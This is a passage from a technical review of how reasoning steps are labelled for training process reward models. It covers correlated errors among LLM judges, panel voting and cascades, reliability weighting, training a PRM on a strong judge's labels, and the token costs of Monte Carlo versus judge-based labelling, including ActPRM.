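Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the joint errors come from the *p*₁*p*₂ term, which does not depend on the correlation. A model from another family may also be less accurate.

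In the illustration, using judges from different families instead of the same family lowers the correlation between their errors from 0.52 to 0.47, which reduces the share of steps that both judges get wrong from 12.3% to 11.5%. Raising both judges' accuracy from 80% to 85% at a correlation of 0.47 reduces that share to 8.2%. The real gain from more accurate judges may be smaller, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models. Still, a developer who has to choose should usually prefer a more accurate second judge to one that differs more from the first.

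A second judge helps by disagreeing with the first when the first is wrong. If the two are equally accurate, the share of the first judge's errors that the second exposes is 1 − (rate at which both are wrong / first judge's error rate). In the illustration, this is 1 − 11.5/20 = 42%, compared with 80% if the judges' errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues measured averages of 39% and 43% for their two kinds of probe, so more than half of the better model's errors went unnoticed.

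### Unanimous and wrong

Liu's main panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The table shows how often the panel's most common answer was right, and how much more reliable that answer was when all four models agreed. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on all problems | Problems with a unanimous answer | Accuracy when unanimous |
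|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

Each AIME exam has 30 problems, so the two perfect scores cover only ten and six answers. The GPQA figure also comes from a small sample, with 20 right answers out of 26. Liu examined the six failures and found that two were right answers in a format the grading program did not recognise. Counting them as right gives 22 out of 26, or 85%. Such grading faults also inflate the error correlation, because every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake.

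The other four failures were real errors that the models made for shared reasons. One question asked for the enthalpy of formation of a compound. All four models answered in kJ per mole, the usual unit in textbooks, and gave 1,900, but the reference answer was the same quantity per gram. A panel of step judges could likewise share a convention, such as accepting a formula without checking the condition it depends on.

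Unanimity is least reliable on MMLU-Pro, where the models choose from ten options and those that err often pick the same one. Binary step labels allow only one wrong answer, so all judges that mislabel a step agree with each other. The 99.5% figure for unanimous answers on MATH-500 is therefore a poor guide to how reliable unanimous step labels would be.

One model's agreement with itself can mislead even more. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 answers per question from each model tested. In one set of GPQA results, self-agreement was at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

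Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues give a model two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. The rate at which this happens is a lower limit on how often both models accept a false claim. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text outputs were false. Without labels, between 2% and 11% could be proven false using this test.

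A project could adapt this test to steps by copying a step and changing its result. In the multiples-of-7 problem, two judges that accept both 105 + 196 = 301 and 105 + 196 = 299 share a false accept. But the test misses judges that accept 299 and reject 301, because their labels are consistent. It also works best for calculations, where a changed result must be wrong.

### Panels and trained verifiers

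Liu also compared the panel with four trained models that score solutions. Two were Qwen's 7B and 72B PRMs. The others were AceMath-72B-RM, which gives a whole solution one score, and ThinkPRM-14B, which writes out its judgement of each step. The panel and each model had to pick one of the same twelve solutions by Qwen3-235B. The panel picked the solution whose answer the most panel members had reached themselves.

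| Method of choosing | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 answers | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 26.8% |
| Panel | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Perfect selector | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

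The panel is first or tied for first on every benchmark, but its lead over the best trained model is small. It leads by one problem on AIME 2025, five out of 500 on MATH-500, and seven out of 198 on GPQA. The MATH-500 and GPQA differences are not statistically significant, but the panel's lead over the other three trained models on MATH-500 is significant.

The panel also has an advantage in this comparison because its members solve the problem themselves, and some are stronger than the model that wrote the solutions. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of twelve answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 alone gave 63.3% accuracy, more than the panel could have reached by choosing among Qwen's solutions. When the panel answered the same exam directly, removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised its accuracy from 70% to 77%, and removing Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%. Liu acknowledges that the panel doesn't beat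 its strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength.

The panel receives only final answers, so it cannot find a wrong step in a solution that ends correctly. It therefore cannot replace a PRM for a developer who needs step labels, but it can supply a missing reference answer for a judge or a Monte Carlo method to use.

Answers that models agree on can also replace true answers in training. Liu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own solutions, keeping only those that matched the consensus of three other models. Its MATH-500 score rose by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 for training on solutions with the true answer and 1.5 for solutions that matched the model's own most common answer. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.5 points with the other models' consensus and 9.0 with its own most common answer. The other models' consensus therefore worked better than the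 model's own most common answer only for the smaller model, though each figure comes from a single training run.

### Calling more models only when two disagree

If two models already agree, calling others often doesn't change the answer. Liu tested a *cascade* of four models that first calls two and accepts their answer if they agree. If they disagree, it calls the other two and takes the most common of the four answers. On MATH-500 the first two disagreed on 11% of problems, so the cascade averaged 2 + 0.11 × 2 ≈ 2.2 calls per problem instead of four.

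| Benchmark | Problems sent to all four models | Calls per problem | Accuracy of first two | Accuracy of cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 11% | 2.2 | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 60% | 3.2 | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| GPQA | 70% | 3.4 | 31.3% | 36.9% |

The cascade was as accurate as the full panel on all three benchmarks. It saves little on hard problems, where the first two models usually disagree.

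The saving is more certain when step labels are binary and three judges decide by majority. If the first two judges agree, the third can't change the result, so a cascade that calls the third only when they disagree gives the same labels as calling all three every time. In the illustration, the first two judges disagree on 17% of steps, so the cascade needs 2.17 calls per step instead of three. With judges that disagree as often as Claude and Qwen's PRM did, it would need about 2.4.

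A cascade cannot correct errors that its first two judges share, because it sends on only the steps they disagree about. It therefore makes sense to put the two judges with the fewest joint errors first, even if a third is more accurate than either. Checking a small random sample of the agreed steps would show how many errors the cascade misses.

### Weighting judges by their reliability

A simple majority vote gives good and poor judges equal weight. If judges err independently, the best weight for a judge with accuracy *a* is log[*a*/(1 − *a*)]. A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. If two 70% judges disagree with a 90% judge, their combined weight is 1.69, so the 90% judge's label is chosen. That label has a 62% chance of being right if correct and incorrect steps are equally common. A judge that is right half the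 time gets zero weight, and one that is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote.

Calculating these weights requires each judge's accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it without knowing the true labels. Their method starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's accuracy from how often the judge matches that guess. It then weights the votes by estimated accuracy to get better labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

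Rating judges by their agreement with one another works if their errors are independent once the true label is known, but it can fail badly if they share errors. Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time, while B and C always give the same label and are right 70% of the time. B and C always form the majority, so they start with perfect ratings. A matches them on only 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of steps, so it gets the lowest rating despite being the most accurate judge. The final labels are 70% accurate, although A alone would have given 90%.

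Real judges are less extreme, but the method has done little to improve their results. On Kohli's four datasets, it scored between 1.3 points worse and 0.8 points better than a simple majority. Weighting the judges by accuracy measured on human labels gained at most 0.2 points. Liu also weighted the panel by measured accuracy, which changed the results by about a point at most and made them slightly worse on GPQA.

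In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) tests whether to keep all judges or drop the weak ones when judges choose the better of two responses. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs, weighting all 38 judges by reliability gave 73.9% accuracy, and keeping only the best five gave 79.3%. But Li argues that weak judges are worth keeping if the aim is a reliable probability instead of a single verdict, because their disagreement helps identify uncertain cases.

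Li scores probabilities by the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.69. Dawid and Skene's method scored 1.68 because it counted the correlated votes as independent evidence, which produced probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. Li then used human labels to fit a calibration curve, which converts the panel's combined score into a more realistic probability. After calibration, the full panel scored 0.016 and the best five judges scored 0.019. The full panel also beat the best five on the other three benchmarks.

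These calibrated scores look too high. Calibration raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%, but a curve applied to one combined score cannot separate right from wrong verdicts that have the same score. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the right answers had the same code in the data, so the curve could learn to predict that code regardless of the judges' verdicts. If so, the comparison provides little evidence about which judges to keep. The theoretical argument still holds, because more information cannot make a perfectly calibrated forecast worse, but a project with few human labels may not be able to calibrate a large panel well.

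More elaborate methods learn from human labels when to trust each model. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a small network on features such as how similar three models' answers were and how coherent their reasoning looked. The network beat the best single model by 4.6 points and the majority vote by 8.1, but it needed about 3,200 questions with known answers.

With only two judges, a simpler method is to have people label a few hundred steps and count how often the step is correct under each of the four combinations of the judges' labels. This doesn't require assuming that the judges' errors are independent, because the counts already include shared errors. In the illustration, the judges would agree on about 249 of 300 labelled steps, enough to estimate their 14% error rate on those steps with a standard error of about two percentage points.

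## Training a dedicated model to label steps

A project can have one strong judge label a large set of steps once, then train a small PRM to reproduce those labels, so that a panel of judges doesn't have to read every new trace. This is only a proposal for BCPG-NSA, but Yang and colleagues tried it with a single LLM judge in *Beyond the First Error*, also from May 2025. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.7 million labelled steps.

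### One strong judge or several weak ones

The team's human checkers found o1 right on 96.3% of steps, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The checkers had bachelor's or graduate degrees and worked with the reference answers.

Voting would not close this gap. If three judges were each right 72.6% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 82% of the time. With the error correlation of 0.47 that Liu measured between models from different families, it would be right only 74% of the time. A consensus filter on two such judges would discard 21% of the steps, and the labels it kept would be only 79% accurate.

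The figure for o1 is probably too high, because o1 helped to label these traces and the checkers read its reasons before deciding. A persuasive argument could have led them to accept a wrong label. But even at 86%, o1 alone would beat the vote among three independent weaker judges.

### From o1's labels to a PRM

Yang and colleagues say only that a reasoning model judged their training data. But the training example in their appendix has scores and reasons from o1, so o1 probably labelled the whole set.

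The solutions came from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the team had fine-tuned on about 2,000 long traces. A language model had divided those traces into steps by meaning, so the fine-tuned model learned to mark its own step boundaries. The problems came from the training set of MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and from the AIME exams of 1983 to 2023. The judge followed the same rules as in BCPG-NSA for steps after an error, plus a rule that the last step is correct only if its answer matches the reference.

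The PRM reads the problem and the steps so far, and gives step *i* a score *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Let *y*ᵢ be the judge's label, 1 or 0. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the steps of a solution:

*L* = −Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

If the PRM scores a step at 0.9 and the judge accepted it, the step adds −log 0.9 = 0.11 to the loss. If the judge rejected it, the step adds −log 0.1 = 2.30. (Yang and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign and with the label and the score exchanged. This must be a slip, because it would require the logarithm of 0.)

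### What the steps after the first error add

The appendix example shows how much a first-error label leaves out. The problem gives the distances and times of five runners and asks who had the second-highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, so her speed was 1.6. In step 5 of 11, the model divides the wrong way round and gets 0.625, which puts Carla, at about 1.22, in second place. Steps 6 to 8 repeat the mistake, even though step 8 is supposed to be a check. In step 9 the model catches the slip, and it ends with the right answer, Briana. The labels from o1 are

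1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1

Training data that stop at the first error would keep the first five labels and drop the other six. A PRM trained on such data gets no examples of a failed check like step 8, or of a correct step that follows a wrong one, so it has to extrapolate when it scores such steps in a long trace.

To test whether this matters, the team trained three PRMs. The first learned from every step. The second learned from the same solutions, but only up to the first error. The third also stopped at the first error, but had extra solutions to make up for the lost labels. Each PRM then picked one of *N* solutions per problem by the score of the last step. The table gives the share of problems for which each PRM picked a correct answer.

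| Labels used | MATH-500, *N* = 8 | MATH-500, *N* = 64 | AIME 2024, *N* = 8 | AIME 2024, *N* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error | 76.4% | 78.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first error, more solutions | 77.0% | 79.2% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Every step | 78.6% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 23.3% |

With the same solutions, labelling every step always helped, by 0.2 to 2.2 points on MATH-500. The extra solutions removed most of that advantage. On MATH-500, the third PRM was behind the PRM trained on every step at *N* = 8, ahead at 16 and 32, and level at 64. On AIME, the PRM trained on every step stayed ahead, but by only one or two problems out of 30.

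So the labels after the first error mainly provide more training data per solution, which is useful when solutions are long. The experiment gives little evidence that PRMs learn anything from them that they can't learn from first-error labels. But it was poorly suited to detecting such a difference, because it measured only the choice of a final answer. Scoring the three PRMs step by step on traces that contain self-corrections would have been a more direct test.

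### How accurately the trained model labels steps

The team tested the finished PRM and several older ones step by step on 800 solutions. F1 here combines precision and recall, unlike ProcessBench F1. The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

| PRM | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong steps accepted for every 100 correct steps in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 | 14 |
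| Qwen's 7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 | 56 |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd data | 0.613 | 0.994 | 0.758 | 63 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, another open PRM | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 | 2 |

F1 understates the gap between the first two rows. One PRM accepted 63 wrong steps for every 100 correct ones, so the test set must contain at least 63 wrong steps per 100 correct ones. A judge that accepted every step would therefore have an F1 of at most 0.76, and Qwen's PRM scores 0.768. The new PRM rejects more correct steps than Qwen's but accepts a quarter as many wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from the thresholds, since a higher cutoff would make Qwen's PRM stricter.

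The test set also favours the new PRM. Its labels combine o1's judgements with human annotation, so a PRM trained to label steps as o1 does may score well even where it repeats o1's mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test becomes circular when the judge that supplied the training reward, or one from the same family, also does the final evaluation. The same concern applies when the judge supplied training labels. The new PRM also benefits because the test solutions came from the model that wrote its training solutions, and because the test labels follow rules that the other PRMs had not been trained on.

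Self-correction lowered the accuracy of Qwen's PRM from 98% to 88% and that of Skywork's from 93% to 59%. Yang and colleagues used this result to motivate their method but report no figure for their own PRM, so it is unclear how far the new labels solve the problem.

Tests on final answers are fairer because they do not use o1's labels. With 64 solutions per problem, the new PRM picked a right answer for 81.6% of MATH-500, against 77.8% for the best of the others. On 675 olympiad problems it scored 51.0% against 45.8%. On AIME 2024 it only tied with the released Math-Shepherd PRM, at eight problems out of 30. (A 14-billion-parameter version scored 96.4% on MATH, so far above the smaller one that the figure may be a misprint.)

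The PRM also worked on another model's traces. For each AIME 2024 problem, the team took ten solutions by a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, at most two of them correct. They divided the traces into steps by simple rules instead of by meaning, starting a new step either at words that signal reflection or at blank lines. With the first rule, the new PRM picked a correct answer for 16 problems and Qwen's PRM for 11. With the second, the totals were 15 and 10.

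As with the Monte Carlo PRMs, these scores partly reflect answer checking, because the PRM ranks each solution by its last step and the training label for that step depends on the final answer.

### The comparison with Monte Carlo labels

The team also labelled nearly a million steps by Monte Carlo estimation, with eight completions per step. This took about 23,040 Nvidia A100 chip-hours, or roughly 83 chip-seconds per step. A cluster of 64 chips would need 15 days. The team calls the LLM judge much more efficient but gives no comparable figure.

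They then trained one PRM on these labels and another on the judge's labels for the same solutions. On MATH-500 the judge's labels were better at every *N*:

| Model that wrote the solutions | *N* | Monte Carlo labels | LLM judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 8 | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 64 | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 8 | 38.6% | 46.6% |
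| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 64 | 43.6% | 51.8% |

Both methods label a solution's last step by its final answer, so they should give that step the same label. The advantage must therefore come from the labels on earlier steps, even though solutions are chosen by the last step's score alone. The advantage is about eight points on Llama's solutions and about three on Qwen's. The completer was the same fine-tuned Qwen model, so the Monte Carlo labels showed which steps that model could reach the correct answer from, which is less useful for judging another model's work.

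To check how much the completer matters, the team also labelled 1,000 solutions twice, once with each of these two models as the completer. The hard labels matched on only 79% of steps, so the two completers' error rates must add up to at least 21%. They matched less often in solutions with more steps.

### How well current models label steps

Judges have become much better since GPT-4o. *GPRM* (2026) lists a ProcessBench F1 of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) tested newer models on logic problems where the position of the first error is certain. Chi and Wang started from a chain of steps that a program had proved, corrupted one step, checked that it no longer followed from the earlier ones, and recomputed the rest from the false result. GPT-4o found the first error in 16%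 of cases, GPT-5 in 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5%. Gemini labelled 94.1% of all individual steps correctly.

In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 as the only judge of whether each step was valid and whether it made progress. Two computer scientists reviewed 200 of its labels and the reasons it gave, and 86.5% were approved by both. That is lower than o1's 96.3%, but progress is harder to judge than correctness, and each label needed approval from two people rather than one.

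Whether PRMs still compete with such judges depends mostly on the subject. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic, and had people label the first error in each. They tested 13 PRMs and 11 general models on these solutions and on ProcessBench. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert errors into sound chains of clinical reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. Their measure, PRMScore, averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for finding correct ones. The table also includes the olympiad-level proofs of Pandit and colleagues, where balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones.

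| Subject | Measure | Best general model | Best PRM | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (ProcessBench) | F1 for first errors | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 84.4 | Qwen's 72B, 78.3 | Sun and colleagues |
| Olympiad-level proofs | Balanced accuracy | GPT-5, 86.5 | Universal-PRM-7B, 64.2 | Pandit and colleagues |
| Science and logic | F1 for first errors | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 64.4 | Qwen's 72B, 37.4 | Sun and colleagues |
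| Medicine | PRMScore | GPT-5.4, 75.4 | Qwen3-8B trained on the same kind of data, 86.6 | Zheng and colleagues |

The best PRM is only six points behind on ordinary mathematics. On the proofs, Qwen's 72B PRM has a balanced accuracy of 55.8%, compared with 50% for accepting every step. General models can also catch up with PRMs by reasoning before they answer. On ProcessBench, reasoning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 59.3 to 75.7, slightly above the 73.5 of Qwen's 7B PRM. In science and logic, Qwen3-8B with reasoning scored 39.8, more than any of the 13 PRMs.

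Newer general models are not always better judges by these measures. GPT-5.5 scored 72.7 on ProcessBench without reasoning and 80.1 with it, well below the listed score for o1-mini. It seems to flag too many steps as errors. On the faulty science and logic solutions, without reasoning, it flagged a step before the labelled error 41.7% of the time and missed the error 18.1% of the time. Some of these early flags may be real errors that the annotators overlooked, or gaps that they were willing to excuse, so such scores become harder to interpret as judges approach the annotators' own ability.

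Medicine is the only subject where a PRM does best, and the only one where the PRM was trained on examples made in the same way as the test. The PRM could have learned to spot traces of the editing used to insert errors. It found 81.3% of the wrong steps in chains written by experts and 69.1% in chains written by models, which fits this explanation if machine-edited sentences stand out more in human prose. Zheng and colleagues argue against it because four of six general models had a gap in the same direction without such training. Even so, naturally occurring errors would be a better test.

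### What a dedicated model gains and inherits

A project can run a PRM on its own machines and score each trace in one forward pass. Because the weights are fixed, the same trace gets the same scores each time. The scores are continuous, so the project can choose a stricter or more lenient threshold without scoring the traces again.

A PRM also needs no reference answer, so it works on problems with unknown answers. But the judge had the answer and the full solution, so some of its labels rest on information the PRM lacks. On the step-level test, the PRM's precision and recall imply that at least 79% of its labels were right. That is higher than the 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also had to give a sound reason, but far below o1's 96.3%.

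A PRM trained on many of a judge's labels can avoid the judge's occasional random errors, but it repeats the judge's frequent errors every time. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of sign errors, at random. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the PRM gives every sign error a score of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects them all. If the judge also accepts 80% of the steps that apply a theorem without checking its conditions, the PRM learns to score these steps at 0.8 and accepts them all. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's ability limits the accuracy of their labels.

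The medical PRM shows roughly how much better labels help. Without the physicians' review of its training data, the share of wrong steps it found fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of sound chains in which it raised a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

A PRM is also limited by its training data. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on at most 10,240 tokens at a time, but the AIME solutions in their tests averaged 12,908. A change of subject reduces accuracy more than a change in length. In science and logic, the four best PRMs missed the first error in 52.7% of faulty solutions on average, compared with 26.6% for the four best general models. The PRMs did worst on errors of knowledge, such as a false fact about biology, missing 67.2% of them. On the medical benchmark, the best mathematical PRM found only 31.7% of wrong steps.

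How well a labeller will work on a new subject is hard to predict from its scores on the subject it was trained on. Zheng and colleagues trained three base models on the same medical data, and all three had PRMScores between 86 and 88. On ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark, the one based on Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 55.3, even though it had never trained on labelled mathematics, while the one based on Llama had 25.2. Training another Llama model on Chi and Wang's logic data raised its F1 from 4.1 to only 19.2. A project that moves its labeller to a new subject therefore needs some human labels from that subject to check whether the labeller still works.

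### The missing comparison with two judges

A PRM could also learn from labels on which an LLM judge and an existing PRM agree, but no published study appears to have trained one this way. As a result, there appears to be no direct comparison between labels from such a pair and labels from one strong judge.

The nearest case is PathFinder-PRM, which Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained on about 400,000 examples in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*. They took steps that already had human or Monte Carlo labels and had a 32-billion-parameter model assess each step's calculation, consistency with earlier steps, and overall correctness. They then applied a consensus filter to individual Monte Carlo-labelled steps. A step that Monte Carlo estimation had accepted was kept only if the model passed it on all three counts, and a rejected step was kept only if the model failed it on at least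 one. Adding about 55,000 filtered Monte Carlo examples to the human-labelled data raised ProcessBench F1 from 65.2 to 69.5. This comparison does not isolate the filter's effect, because the gain may come from having more data of a different kind.

A consensus filter would also be a better choice than the intersection rule for a test with an LLM judge and a PRM. If Claude was nearly always right in BCPG-NSA, 42% of the tokens that the intersection rejected (39 million of 92 million) belonged to correct steps.

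Sun and colleagues see a chance to combine the two kinds of judge, because general models tend to flag too many errors and PRMs too few. But this difference is a problem for training data. When the PRM misses half of the first errors, a consensus filter would discard many that only the LLM judge found, and those examples are the most useful for training a better PRM.

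## What each labelling method costs, and labelling only uncertain solutions

A project that uses a consensus filter needs two sets of labels for every solution, including the solutions it discards. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, estimated how much text language models had to generate to label the training data for Qwen's PRM, for AURORA's and for their own. They reduced the amount needed for their own data with a method called ActPRM, which sends the LLM judge only the solutions that a PRM is unsure about.

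### Tokens per solution

The estimate uses averages over about a million solutions that Qwen models wrote for problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems. The average solution has *S* = 8.845 steps and *R* = 625 tokens. The judge, QwQ-32B, replies with *C* = 1,920 tokens on average, about three times the length of the solution, because it discusses each paragraph before giving a verdict.

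Monte Carlo estimation runs eight completions from every step. A completion from an early step has most of the solution left to write and one from a late step has very little, so Duan and colleagues count half a solution for each:

*S* × 8 × *R*/2 = 8.845 × 8 × 312.5 ≈ 22,100 tokens

Qwen's filter needs these completions and one judge's reply. For AURORA, Duan and colleagues assume four prompts and therefore four replies.

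| Method | Generated tokens per solution | Solutions labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation, eight completions | 22,100 | 860,000 | 19.0 billion |
| Qwen's filter | 24,000 | 860,000 | 20.7 billion |
| AURORA, assuming four prompts | 7,700 | 690,000 | 5.3 billion |
| One judge (ActPRM) | 1,920 | 624,000 | 1.2 billion |

By this count the filter costs about 12.5 times as much as one judge. Only about 40% of Qwen's solutions passed, so each one that survived cost 24,000/0.4 = 60,000 tokens, or 31 judge's replies. (Duan and colleagues write that the filter removed 40% of the solutions, but Zhang and colleagues report that it kept 40%.)

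Running the judge first would avoid most of the completions, which make up 92% of the filter's cost. If the judge puts the first error at step 6, for example, the project only has to check that at least one completion succeeds from step 5 and that all eight fail from step 6. That takes 16 completions, or roughly 5,000 tokens, instead of about 71 completions. If the judge finds no error and the final answer is right, the project needs no completions, because the solution itself shows that the answer can be reached from each of its steps. This version would also keep some solutions that the full filter discards because all eight completions happened to fail from an earlier, correct step. Those solutions are probably worth keeping.

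The gap between the two methods widens as traces get longer, because Monte Carlo estimation generates completions from more steps and each completion is longer. For a trace ten times as long, with ten times as many steps, Monte Carlo estimation would take 100 times as many tokens, about 2.2 million. The judge would take 19,200 tokens if its reply grew in proportion to the trace.

### What the estimate leaves out

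The count gives every token equal weight, but a model with 72 billion parameters needs about ten times as much computation per token as one with 7 billion. Qwen's judge had 72 billion parameters, and its completers came in both sizes. The figure of 12.5 therefore holds for computation only if all the completers were as large as the judge. If they had all been the smaller size, the completions would have taken about as much computation as the judge's reply (22,100 × 7 compared with 1,920 × 72), and the filter would have taken only 2.1 times as much as the judge alone.

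The reply length is also borrowed from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Qwen and AURORA both used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which probably wrote shorter replies. If its replies were half as long as QwQ-32B's, the filter would generate 24 times as many tokens as one judge.

AURORA's total of 5.3 billion is the least certain. *AURORA* describes using three prompts in its experiments, which would lower the total to 4.0 billion. One of the published prompts is also for a list of labels with no explanation, so the reply would be only a few dozen tokens long. But the judge answered several times under each prompt, and the estimate counts one answer. With five answers per prompt, the total would be five times as high. The printed formula also mistakenly adds *S*, the number of steps, for splitting solutions into steps, which comes to about nine tokens per solution. The splitting model had to write out the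 whole solution again, so Duan and colleagues seem to have meant *R*, which would raise the total from 5.3 to 5.7 billion.

Qwen's total is probably too low for the PRMs it released, because the 860,000 solutions come from the smaller of its two experiments. For the released models, Zhang and colleagues describe using about 500,000 questions with six to eight solutions per question, which makes at least 3 million solutions and 72 billion tokens.

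Finally, the estimate covers only the text that models generate, not the text they take as input. For ActPRM, this leaves out the PRM's own pass over a million solutions, though that pass takes little compute. Ding and colleagues found that their 7B PRM processed 44 solutions a second on four Nvidia A100 chips. At that speed, a million solutions would take less than seven hours.

### How ActPRM decides what to label

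A PRM usually has one output layer, or head, which turns the model's internal state at the end of a step into a score. ActPRM puts many heads on one 7B model. They start from different random values, and an extra term in the training loss keeps each head near its starting point so that the heads stay different. The heads share the rest of the model, so adding more takes little extra compute. In tests, the benefit levelled off at about 32 heads.

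Let *μ* be the average of the heads' scores for a step and *σ* their standard deviation. A step counts as uncertain if

max(*μ*, 1 − *μ*) < 0.95 or *σ* > 0.005

The condition on *μ* catches middling scores, and the condition on *σ* catches disagreement between heads. ActPRM checks each step up to and including the first one with an average below 0.5, which is where the PRM places the error. One uncertain step is enough to send the whole solution to the judge. These invented solutions show the rule at work:

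| Average score of each step | Largest *σ* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.003 | Skipped |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.03, 0.60 | 0.004 | Skipped, because the PRM is sure that step 3 is wrong and ignores step 4 |
| 0.99, 0.80, 0.97 | 0.004 | Sent to the judge, because 0.80 is middling |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.012 | Sent to the judge, because the heads disagree |

Skipped solutions are not labelled or used in training. The PRM is trained on each batch of judged solutions before it scores the next, so the selection changes as the PRM improves.

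When the judge is sent only uncertain solutions, the PRM's confident mistakes go uncorrected. Disagreement between heads offers limited protection, since all the heads use the same internal state and can easily be wrong together. Sending the judge a small random sample of the skipped solutions would show how common such mistakes are.

### Half the labels for the same score

Duan and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 solutions, each to a different problem, which QwQ-32B had labelled in full. With half of the labels, ActPRM reached a ProcessBench F1 of 67.3, the same as training on all of them. Training on a random half gave a score 3.3 points lower. With 62.5% of the labels, ActPRM reached 68.0. Using both conditions worked better than using either alone.

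The thresholds of 0.95 and 0.005 came from a search over twelve combinations, which the team appears to have compared by their scores on ProcessBench itself. The best combination's result is therefore slightly inflated. But most of the other combinations also beat random selection at the same cost, so the advantage doesn't depend on these exact thresholds.

In the larger run, the PRM from this experiment scored 1,061,763 new solutions, and QwQ-32B labelled 563,030 of them, 47% fewer than if it had labelled them all. After training on these labels, the PRM had an F1 of 75.0, compared with 74.3 for AURORA's PRM and 73.5 for Qwen's 7B PRM. Training Qwen's PRM further on the same data raised its score to 76.0. On PRMBench, however, where the errors were made by altering correct steps, ActPRM tied with Qwen's PRM.

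Duan and colleagues point out that ActPRM used 6% of the labelling budget of Qwen's PRM. Not using Monte Carlo estimation accounts for a factor of 12.5 in this 17-fold reduction, and selecting fewer solutions to label accounts for a factor of only 1.4.

The judge was also much better. QwQ-32B has an F1 of 81.6 on ProcessBench, and the judge in Qwen's filter has 61.2. Even without any selection, 100,000 solutions labelled by QwQ-32B gave a PRM with an F1 of 67.3. Qwen's larger run had reached 66.5 with 1.5 million filtered solutions, at a cost of about 72 billion tokens instead of 0.2 billion. The problems and solutions differed, so the comparison is loose, but a gap of that size suggests that a team should look for a better judge before it adds a second method. (Qwen had no such choice in January 2025, since QwQ-32B came out in March.)

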